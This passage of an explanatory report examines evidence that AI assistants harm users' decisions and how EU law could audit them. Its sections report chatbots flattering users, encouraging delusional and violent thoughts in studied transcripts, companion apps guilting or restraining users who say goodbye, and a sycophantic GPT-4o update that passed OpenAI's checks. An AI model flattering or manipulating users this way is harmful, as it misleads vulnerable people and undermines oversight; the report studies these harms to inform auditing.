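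The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential also rose between late 2024 and late 2025. Claude, the people who rate it, or both may have changed, and the study couldn't separate the two explanations.

The researchers also could not follow a person from one conversation to the next. If someone asked Claude about the same marriage in 30 separate chats, they would see 30 unrelated conversations, each perhaps only mildly worrying.

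### Flattery and distress at other scales

Anthropic's later study, *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), identified about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. About 11% concerned personal finance. A grading model found sycophancy in 9% of all the conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Claude was also sycophantic twice as often when users pushed back (18%) as when they did not (9%). This supports testing an assistant with a customer who argues.

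OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Based on the 800 million weekly users that Sharma and colleagues cite, that would be about 1.2 million and 560,000 people. These numbers describe the users' condition, not ChatGPT's effect on them, since any population that large includes many people in distress. OpenAI also warns that the estimates may change materially, because even a small rate of false alarms can distort them when a condition is so rare.

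Anthropic has also let three outside research groups each analyze roughly 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026, using their own questions. A Stanford group found that people set the direction in nearly three-quarters of conversations and usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it word for word. This suggests that the people who sent Claude's scripts unchanged were not typical. However, the groups saw only categories and percentages, so nobody could read the original conversations to check whether a poorly worded question had put them in the wrong category.

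### Transcripts from people who report harm

When users share their own chats, researchers can read the full conversations. For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who said, or whose families said, that chatbot use had harmed them psychologically. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o. All 19 users showed signs of delusional thinking, such as believing they had discovered faster-than-light travel or awakened a conscious machine.

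The chatbots often flattered these users, and in 37.5% of their messages they attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases and discouraged them in about a sixth. They responded better to suicidal thoughts, but discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of cases.

In the logs, conversations went on for more than twice as long, on average, after a message expressing romantic interest, whether sent by the user or the chatbot, as after other messages. The chatbot's affection may have kept people talking, or people already in love with a chatbot may have had more to say to it.

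Two of the researchers checked by hand every message that the grading model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flags for suicidal thoughts but only 82 of the 133 for violent thoughts, so 38% of the violence flags were false alarms. An auditor who relied only on the model's totals would have overstated the number of violent messages by more than half.

The 19 people volunteered, and many came from a support group, so their logs can't be used to estimate how common such experiences are. Moore and colleagues also had no logs from people who used chatbots just as heavily and stayed well. If chatbots flatter those people equally often, flattery alone can't explain why some users become deluded.

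Collections of complaints have the same weakness, because nobody knows how many affected people never came forward. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports that the Human Line Project, a nonprofit for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI, had documented almost 300 cases of delusional spirals. Even without a full count, that is enough to justify an investigation.

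Such transcripts can still improve an auditor's tests. *DelusionEval* (2026) turned chats from 18 affected users into 677 conversation histories and found that current chatbots still behaved in ways associated with delusional spirals. Real people wrote the user's side, which removes one weakness of simulated users. However, the new chatbot continues a conversation that an older one has already led astray, and it might never have reached that point by itself.

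### How companion apps respond to a goodbye

Companion apps sell friendship, romance or emotional support, and many earn more when people stay longer. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested what these apps do when someone tries to leave.

In three sets of real chatbot conversations, between 11.5% and 23.2% contained a farewell, and long conversations were more likely to include one. A farewell gives an app a clear signal that it is about to lose the user's attention.

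The researchers then tested six popular apps, 200 times each. GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with the app's character, and then sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now." Two of the researchers read the replies and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. They found manipulation in 59% of replies from PolyBuzz, 57% from Talkie, 31% from Replika, 26.5% from Character.ai and 13.5% from Chai. The rate across these five apps was 37.4%. They found no manipulation in replies from the sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on wellness and is run as a public benefit corporation.

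To test whether the tactics work, De Freitas and colleagues recruited 1,161 adults to talk for 15 minutes to a companion chatbot built for the experiment. Participants then had to say goodbye, and the chatbot answered either neutrally or with one of five manipulative messages taken from the app tests. After that, they could leave or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a later experiment, 1,137 people read one such exchange with an invented app and rated, from 0 to 100, how likely they would be to stop using it.

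| Reply to the goodbye | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Average time people stayed | Intention to quit the app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A polite farewell | – | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 60 |
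| Fear of missing out | "Before you go, I want to say one more thing." | 16% | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Restraint | The character grabs the user's arm | 13% | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The character carries on talking | 3% | Not tested | Not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

Every tactic tested kept people in the conversation longer than the neutral reply did, but enjoyment wasn't the reason. The promise of "one more thing" made people curious, while other tactics made them angry enough to answer back. The researchers read 250 of the conversations in which people had kept writing, and in about three-quarters the person repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were replying out of politeness. If a company counted those messages as engagement, its figures would include people who were trying to leave.

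Clinging or coercive messages made people more inclined to quit, to warn others and to think the company deserved a lawsuit. The "one more thing" message kept people in the chat longest, yet it did no worse than the neutral reply on any of these measures. The neutral reply in this last experiment was a curt "Okay. That's all for now", so the "one more thing" message might have looked worse against a warmer one. Even so, companies can't count on customers to punish the most effective tactic.

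The app tests are good evidence of a technique, and anyone can repeat them. They don't show that the companies designed the replies, especially on apps where users create the characters, though the European Commission reads the AI Act as not requiring that intention. Harm is much harder to establish. The most effective message kept people an average of 82 seconds longer. If that happened every day, which nobody has tested, the extra time would come to about eight hours a year. Whether those hours matter depends on what a lonely user would otherwise have done with them.

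### An update that passed OpenAI's checks

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 shows that a flattering assistant can pass its maker's checks. OpenAI says it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had limited sycophancy.

OpenAI's standard tests looked good before release, but none of the tests it used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the update while others kept the old version. The users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive numbers.

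Two days after the release, it was clear that something was wrong. OpenAI first changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the flattery, then restored the old version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

Unlike most records of everyday use, the A/B test had a comparison group. It missed the fault because it measured whether people liked the assistant and how much they used it. OpenAI has since said it will block a release over such problems even when A/B results look good. That is sensible, but a better test would also measure what the two groups understood and decided.

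OpenAI's account shows that the fault existed and that the checks missed it. The account includes no estimate of how many people acted on the flattery, so the episode is much stronger evidence about the company's testing than about harm to users.

### A lawsuit over medical advice

Lawsuits can reveal what happened to one person. A Florida pastor has sued OpenAI in a California court, alleging that ChatGPT gave him dangerous and inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his claim that the advice led him to delay treatment until he suffered a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in a lung artery.

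The filing contains his allegations but doesn't establish that the advice was wrong or that it caused the delay. *ai chatbot lawsuits* (Moen, 2026), a review of court records published by an app company, reports that no court had found any chatbot company liable for a death or an injury by 25 October 2026. Some companies have settled, but a settlement is not a court finding of liability.

In a case like this, the chat log could show what the assistant wrote, and medical records could show when the patient sought help. The hardest question is whether he would have sought help sooner without the advice. An experiment could measure the advice's effect only across a group, but a court can look for evidence about the individual. If a user wrote that he was about to call a doctor and the assistant persuaded him to wait, that exchange would be better evidence about his decision than any group average.

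However, courts see a skewed selection of cases. People sue over catastrophic injuries that they have noticed and can blame on someone. A saver who overpays for a fund for 30 years without finding out will not sue.

### What users can and can't report

Surveys can include people who would never sue. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, contains one of the better ones. In November 2024, the researchers asked 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode how they saw the chatbot. About 1,700 came from a group of especially heavy users, and the rest from a random sample. The heavy users were slightly more likely to call ChatGPT a friend and to find it more comfortable than talking face to face, but only a minority in either group felt this way.

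The survey's main strength is that the researchers could link answers to records of use. Automated graders found more emotional content in the heavy users' conversations, and across the study a small number of people accounted for a disproportionate share of it. An average over all users would have largely hidden them. Its main weakness is that people chose whether to answer, and the questions appeared in a pop-up on the ChatGPT website. Voice mode was at first available only on phones, so some of the heaviest users may never have seen the questions.

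Phang and colleagues caution that answers may reflect how people see themselves more than how they behave. This matters even more for decision harm, because people can't report influence they didn't notice, and many shoppers in the experiment by Werner and colleagues did not notice the steering. The ratings of Claude suggest that other people notice the influence and like it.

Surveys are more useful for finding out where people are exposed. In F-Secure's *AI chatbots* (2026), a survey of 1,500 people in the United States and the United Kingdom, 35.5% of users said they rarely or never check answers that sound confident. F-Secure sells security products, so it benefits from such worries. But if the figure is roughly right, an auditor of a savings assistant should not assume that customers will look up the fee.

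### After the conversation ends

Everyday records can reveal faults that experiments would miss. A problem that affects one conversation in 6,000 would probably not appear in a study with 2,000 volunteers. Records also include vulnerable people, whom researchers tend to exclude from experiments. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300. Some records, such as the transcripts Moore and colleagues collected, also cover months of use.

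A transcript usually ends before the user makes a decision. In its study of personal guidance, Anthropic says it can't tell from transcripts whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. It proposes to interview users afterwards.

A trial by the UK AI Security Institute shows why following up with users is worthwhile. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes how people from a representative British sample of 2,302 talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Of these people, 75% later said they had followed its advice, though it did not improve their well-being. These are again self-reports, but they suggest that an auditor who finds bad advice in a log should not assume the user ignored it.

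The owner of a savings app is better placed than Anthropic because it holds records of both conversations and purchases. An auditor with both records could see which fund each customer bought after talking to the assistant. If the company changed the assistant on a known date, the auditor could also compare purchases before and after, using customers who never opened the chat to allow for changes in the market. Customers who never opened the chat may differ from those who did, so this comparison would be weaker evidence than random assignment. But it would cover decisions about real savings, and the company would not have to experiment on anyone.

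## Who can audit an assistant, and with what access

As of December 2026, no EU law requires anyone to check regularly whether an assistant worsens its users' decisions, but several rules provide part of what such a check would need. The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online services, will soon give paid auditors and independent researchers access to ChatGPT. The AI Act lets the European Commission test the most capable models itself. Some developers also test their models against limits they have chosen.

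| Route | Who examines | Criterion | Access | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DSA yearly audit | A firm that the company selects and pays | The company's duties under the DSA | Internal data, premises and staff | 6% of worldwide yearly turnover |
| DSA researcher access | Researchers whom a regulator has approved | A research question about systemic risk | The data the regulator approves | 6%, if the company unlawfully refuses |
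| AI Act rules for general-purpose models | The developer, outside evaluators and the Commission | Systemic risks, including harmful manipulation | The model and, for the Commission, its source code | 3% or €15 million |
| AI Act ban on manipulation | A national authority or the Commission's AI Office | The conditions of Article 5 | Information that the authority demands | 7% or €35 million |
| A developer's own limits | The developer | A threshold that the developer wrote | Everything | None |

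### ChatGPT becomes a search engine in law

On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT as a "very large online search engine", a label that brings extra duties. The Commission can give it to search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. ChatGPT was the first AI chatbot to receive it, according to The Straits Times' *ChatGPT becomes first AI chatbot to face tougher EU rules* (2026).

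PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) reports that OpenAI had declared 159.1 million ChatGPT users, compared with 364 million for Google Search and 119 million for Microsoft's Bing. ChatGPT's figure has since risen to 185.6 million for the six months to 30 September 2026, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* page. Both ChatGPT figures count only people who use its search feature.

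Press reports disagree about when the extra duties begin. PPC Land gives the end of December 2026. The European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* allows four months from notification, "i.e. by January 2027". OpenAI therefore still has a few weeks to comply.

The savings app is outside this regime because it is not a search engine and has far fewer than 45 million users. But if the saver asks ChatGPT which of the two funds to buy, an auditor has four possible sources of evidence under the DSA: OpenAI's own risk assessment, a yearly audit, an archive of advertisements, and data for researchers.

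### The risk assessment

Article 34 requires OpenAI to assess the "systemic risks" of its service every year and, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains, before it launches any function likely to affect those risks critically. The listed risks include illegal content and harm to minors, elections, public security, fundamental rights and physical and mental well-being. OpenAI must then take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds.

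Decision harm is not on the list, but parts of it fit the listed risks. Bad medical advice and emotional dependence concern well-being. The saver's loss could fall under consumer protection, which Article 1 includes among the fundamental rights the law protects, in the text reproduced by EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2020)825* (2022). A tendency to recommend overpriced funds to millions of people is plausibly a systemic risk, though a single such recommendation is not.

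OpenAI makes that judgement first, about its own product, and the Commission can punish a company that does it badly. In May 2026, about two years after designating the shopping platform Temu, the Commission fined it €200 million for failing to assess the risks from illegal products. A developer that never examined how its assistant affects people's choices could also be fined, although illegal products are much easier to recognise than worse decisions.

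### The yearly audit

Article 37, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, requires companies to undergo an independent audit at least once a year at their "own expense". The auditor can demand internal data, enter premises and question staff. Outside researchers who send test questions to ChatGPT have far less access. The auditor must also reach a conclusion on the company's compliance with each duty and give an overall opinion.

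The auditor judges whether OpenAI complied with the DSA. For Article 34, this means asking whether OpenAI diligently identified and assessed its risks, which is a different question from whether ChatGPT's users make worse decisions.

The company also chooses many of the benchmarks it is audited against. When the Commission finished its auditing rules, it removed any suggestion that auditors should replace the company's benchmarks with their own, according to Deloitte's *Internet Regulation Updater*. An auditor who disagrees with a benchmark can say so by giving a "positive with comments" conclusion. Deloitte sells audits, so it has an interest in the subject.

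Suppose OpenAI considered flattery under control if an internal test found it in fewer than 5% of replies. An auditor could confirm a rate of 4% and reach a positive conclusion without learning whether any saver chose a worse fund. A good auditor would point out that the test doesn't measure savers' decisions. The auditing rules allow tests of the company's systems, so the auditor could also put savers' questions to ChatGPT directly. But the rules don't require the auditor to recruit volunteers to use ChatGPT and compare their choices with those of people who read a fact sheet.

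The first audit report should be due around January 2028. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024), the first audited period begins four months after notification, and the auditor then has a year to finish. The earliest designated services had the same 16 months and then had to publish their reports within three months, according to EU Reporter. The public may therefore have to wait until about April 2028, unless OpenAI and its auditor finish before the deadlines.

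### The archive of advertisements

Article 39 requires OpenAI to publish an archive of the advertisements it runs. According to PPC Land, each entry contains the advertisement, the advertiser, the dates, the targeting criteria and the number of people reached. Entries must remain for a year after the advertisement last appeared. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for failures in its advertisement archive.

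ChatGPT shows advertisements as "sponsored" cards beneath its answers. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part*, explains that advertisers supply "context hints", which describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. If the archive included these hints, an auditor could see whether a fund company had asked to appear when people mention an inheritance or a fear of running out of money. OpenAI could object that the law covers advertisements aimed at groups of people, whereas a hint selects a conversation. That would be a narrow reading of a rule meant to reveal targeting, but the question is open.

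The archive would not show whether advertising affects ChatGPT's answers. Slaughter and May note that OpenAI says it does not. An auditor could test this by asking the same model the same questions from accounts with and without advertisements, then comparing which products it recommends.

### Data for researchers

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act (DSA) gives researchers two routes to data. Under Article 40(4), researchers vetted by a regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks or check whether a company's remedies work. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, is the national regulator for ChatGPT because OpenAI's EU headquarters are in Dublin. Under Article 40(12), researchers without this vetting, including those at nonprofits, can use data publicly accessible on the service (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026, *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the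 EU*).

Public data will help less with ChatGPT than with a social network, because almost all conversations are private. Researchers could examine the customised versions of ChatGPT that users publish, and perhaps conversations that people share by link, but neither is a fair sample of what ordinary users read.

Vetted access could be much more valuable, because a researcher might request the results of past A/B tests, such as the one OpenAI ran on the flattering update to GPT-4o. But OpenAI would usually not know which fund a user bought, so the researcher would still need to survey users or obtain bank records.

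Early experience with vetted access is mixed. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit, is using it to study whether Google's AI summaries reduce visits to news sites. In Germany, however, applicants had withdrawn six of the eight requests the national regulator received by the end of 2025, according to PPC Land. These are too few requests to judge the system by, but they suggest that getting data can be slow even with a legal right to it. Companies can also object on grounds of trade secrets or confidentiality, as OpenAI could for its hidden instructions and its users' chats.

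### Does the law cover ordinary chat?

ChatGPT often answers without searching the web. It matters greatly whether the DSA's extra duties cover those answers, because ChatGPT can harm users' decisions through advice, flattery and companionship, none of which requires a search.

Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, cites a Politico report that ChatGPT's designation as a search engine leaves most conversation uncovered. The DSA should apply when someone asks ChatGPT to name the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply when the person then discusses whom to vote for. MLex reports that a cross-party group of EU lawmakers has asked the Commission whether the two functions count as one service.

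Vermeulen and Lemoine think Article 34 may extend to chat, because it covers risks from a service "and its related systems" and the chat function may be one. The European Commission gives this reading some support in its press release, where it calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service" and claims the power to investigate "any related system". However, they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its messaging. A company can evidently run a regulated function and an unregulated one in the same app.

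In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) of The Future Society, a nonprofit that works on AI governance, go further. They argue that ChatGPT acts as a search engine even when it is offline, because it answers questions from knowledge absorbed from much of the internet. But the DSA defines a search engine as a service that lets people search, in principle, all websites, and it counts users by their exposure to "indexed" information. A model's memory is not an index in the ordinary sense. Much advice also isn't a search for information, since no website has the answer when a user asks whether to leave her husband.

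The argument about related systems is better because it doesn't require chat to count as search. Search and chat in ChatGPT share a window, a model and a memory of the user, and ChatGPT itself determines when to search the web. Lorente and Gardhouse cite an estimate that it does so for 46% of queries. A saver might ask for funds' current fees, which triggers a search, and then ask which fund suits her, which may not trigger one. An auditor who had to ignore the second answer would miss the advice the saver acted on.

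No court has settled the matter. The designation decision was still unpublished in early September, according to Tobias Mast, a legal scholar quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Stricter EU Rules for ChatGPT* (2026). Mast considers the classification reasonable but notes that lawmakers designed the DSA for services that distribute other people's content, whereas a chatbot also writes its own.

The Commission could have tried to classify ChatGPT as an online platform instead, the category for social networks and marketplaces. But Stan points out that platforms have a "safe harbour", which protects them from liability for what their users post, and OpenAI might have claimed that protection for text its own model wrote. For someone harmed by an assistant's advice, that could have been worse than a gap in the audit rules.

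### The AI Act's rules for the models behind assistants

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which developers can build into many products. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. These duties have applied since August 2025, whether or not an assistant searches the web.

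A Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It defines harmful manipulation as strategically distorting people's behaviour or beliefs through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. It lists long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect as particular concerns.

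This idea is much narrower than decision harm. It would clearly cover a government that used a model to mislead millions of voters. It might not cover the savings app, because 50,000 customers are hardly a large population and a fund sale is hardly a strategic campaign. An assistant that flattered people by accident would fit the definition even less, however many people it affected.

Under the Code, developers should run evaluations that match the best current methods. These can include benchmarks, attempts to provoke bad behaviour, simulations and studies that measure what people do with a model's help. Google DeepMind's nine experiments, which compared a chatbot with information cards, come close to what a thorough evaluation would need. Developers must also bring in qualified independent evaluators unless their model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or they have searched properly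 and found nobody suitable. The second exception could matter for manipulation, because research in this field is young and suitable evaluators may be hard to find.

Developers also decide how much risk they will accept, and must explain their reasons to the Commission's AI Office. The public may see only a summary, so an outsider could learn that a model passed without learning the criteria it had to meet.

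Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral were among the Code's signatories in August 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which contains the manipulation provisions. Meta refused to sign. The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the law.

The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or through independent experts it appoints. It can require access to the model through an API or to its source code. It can also order a developer to reduce a risk, or to restrict or withdraw a model, and fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

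No other route combines such deep access with an examiner the developer did not choose. But the Commission could examine the model behind the savings app in detail without seeing the app owner's instruction to favour the expensive fund.

### The limits developers set for themselves

Google DeepMind is unusual among the leading developers in having a formal threshold for manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "substantially" influence people in high-stakes settings and this can reasonably be expected to cause additional harm "at severe scale". Google DeepMind calls the threshold exploratory, and concluded in its report on Gemini 3 Pro that the model had not reached it.

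The published definition depends mostly on the words "substantially" and "severe", but it attaches no numbers to them. In Google DeepMind's own finance experiments, Gemini strengthened people's beliefs far more often than information cards did. Whether that counts as substantial depends partly on whether splitting an imaginary $1,000 between two funds resembles a high-stakes setting. An outsider can't repeat the judgement without knowing what threshold the company used.

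OpenAI, by contrast, removed persuasion in April 2025 from the risks it tracks under its Preparedness Framework. It chose to handle persuasion through rules on how people may use its products and how its models should behave. There is a case for this, since persuasion does damage through many small influences in ordinary use, and a test designed to find catastrophic abilities may be the wrong tool. But an auditor cannot tell from a usage rule what level of influence OpenAI considers unacceptable.

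Developers can also change their thresholds whenever they like. A threshold is useful mainly because it commits the developer to running a test and giving reasons for the result, which a regulator or journalist can then challenge.

### Proposals, and rules outside the EU

The Commission has been preparing a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law for online services. The Commission's work programme scheduled the draft for the last quarter of 2026. The 2025 consultation covered manipulative website designs, addictive features and advertising that exploits personal weaknesses. Parliament and the Council must still adopt any draft, so it gives auditors no powers yet.

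For the saver, this law could matter more than further rules on AI models. Consumer law is already her easier route, but it is hard for her to prove her case because the company holds the records. BEUC wants to shift more of the burden of proof to companies. A company might then have to show that its assistant did not mislead customers, which would give it a reason to run the comparisons that only it can run cheaply. The change would need limits, because a small firm can't prove the absence of a small effect without thousands of volunteers. It could more reasonably be required to prove that its assistant states every fee.

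The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has called for tests of assistants' cognitive impact. These tests would examine effects on people's own thinking, which neither the DSA audit nor the Code covers. They would be harder to design than tests of output because they would require following users and a comparison group for months.

California relies more on lawsuits. Since January 2026, its law on companion chatbots has required operators to tell users that they are talking to a machine if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts. A user injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Individuals can therefore seek a remedy without waiting for a regulator, but the duties concern disclosure and crises, not the quality of everyday advice.

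New York City law prescribes how to measure bias in automated hiring tools. Employers may use these tools only if an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. The auditor must compare how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer must publish a summary, but the law sets no pass mark. A similar rule for assistants could require companies to publish how users' choices compare with those of people who read a fact sheet, and leave the public to judge the figure.

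### Auditors whom the audited company pays

OpenAI will choose and pay its DSA auditor. An auditor who wants the contract again next year has a reason to be lenient. Hartmann and colleagues would class this arrangement as a commissioned audit.

The DSA rules out the most blatant conflicts of interest, although the company still chooses its auditor. A firm may not audit a company to which it has sold other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months. It also may not audit the same company for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result. Publishing the audit report helps too, because researchers can compare it with their own findings.

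A regulator could take the choice of auditor away from companies without making taxpayers pay. Under the DSA, the Commission already charges the largest services a yearly fee for their supervision. It could collect money for audits in the same way and assign the auditors itself. Companies would object that an assigned auditor might not understand their systems, which is a real problem in a field with few specialists. The AI Act's model evaluations will test how serious this problem is, since the Commission can appoint the experts who carry them out.

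Enforcement has a related weakness. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) points out that the Commission is both a political body and the main enforcer of the DSA, while the United States is threatening trade measures over EU technology rules. It also says a typical investigation takes 18 to 24 months, so an honest auditor's negative report could take a long time to lead to a fine.

### Private conversations

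Records that link people's conversations to their later decisions are some of the most sensitive data a company holds. Olaizola Rosenblat notes that users may reveal their job, health problems, location, political views and emotions in a single session. In *Developing Competency in AI Ethics*, Prégent and Grinbaum (2026) use audit logs as an example of a measure that improves accountability but creates privacy risks.

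Auditors can avoid much of the privacy risk by using test conversations, which contain nobody's secrets, or by running experiments with volunteers who consent. Anthropic shares only categories and percentages from real conversations, which protects users but prevents outsiders from checking the grading. As a compromise, the auditor could write the analysis, and the company could run it on data that never leaves its computers. The auditor would then read a smaller sample of conversations from users who agreed. People who agree may differ from those who refuse, so the auditor should compare the two groups' overall figures.

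### What it would cost

Verfassungsblog cites estimates that DSA compliance costs a single large platform between $150 million and €260 million a year. The lower figure comes from the research centre of a technology trade association, and the higher one from a German foundation. Both cover far more than audits. Even the higher figure would be about €1.40 a year for each of ChatGPT's 185.6 million monthly search users in the EU.

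A study of decisions would be much cheaper. To show that the savings assistant raises purchases of the expensive fund by less than two percentage points, an auditor needs about 25,200 people split into two groups. At an assumed €10 per person, the study would cost roughly €250,000. A two-point increase among 50,000 customers would cost them about €10.8 million over 30 years. But the company would pay for the study while its customers got the benefit, so the company is unlikely to fund it voluntarily.

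A start-up could still be unable to afford this sum. Verfassungsblog cites research that found the EU's data protection law cut small IT firms' profits by 12.1% and large firms' by 4.6%. That law applies to firms of every size, whereas the DSA's extra duties begin at 45 million users. A rule on harm to users' decisions could use a similar cut-off, with a lower one for assistants that advise on money or health. It could require only inexpensive output tests from small firms.

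### No agreed pass mark

The company proposes the benchmarks under the DSA and the acceptable level of risk under the Code. The ban in Article 5 requires "significant" harm but sets no numerical threshold. Two competent auditors could therefore examine the same assistant and disagree about whether it passed, and a company could look for the more lenient auditor.

That is a reason to begin with criteria that need no fine judgement, such as whether an assistant states the fee or invents deadlines. For effects on decisions, regulators could follow New York City's example and require a standard measurement before they set a limit. Once several companies had reported comparable figures, regulators would know what a well-built assistant can achieve and could set a limit with some confidence. Until then, some harmful assistants would escape a penalty, but their figures would be public.

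### A pass that means less than it seems to

The auditing rules require "reasonable" assurance, which means a high level of confidence but not certainty. Few users will read that definition. If an auditor concludes in 2028 that OpenAI assessed its risks diligently, many people may take this to mean that ChatGPT gives safe advice. Even an accurate audit could therefore increase over-reliance, because people might check ChatGPT's answers less often.

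Prégent and Grinbaum describe a similar problem inside companies, where people may believe that completing an ethics checklist meets the requirement. They have people discuss the questions instead of just ticking them off. This may help a design team, but the public sees only the result.

Audits can also go out of date quickly. The first DSA report on ChatGPT may cover 2027 and appear in the spring of 2028, after OpenAI has replaced the models the auditor examined. A single update can change an assistant's behaviour within days, as the flattering version of GPT-4o did in April 2025. A certificate for an assistant should therefore name the version, the kinds of users and decisions, the baseline and the largest harm that the evidence does not rule out. It should lapse when the company substantially changes the model or its instructions, unless the company repeats the main tests. A company could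 reasonably object to repeating a large experiment for every small update, but it can rerun a set of test conversations overnight.
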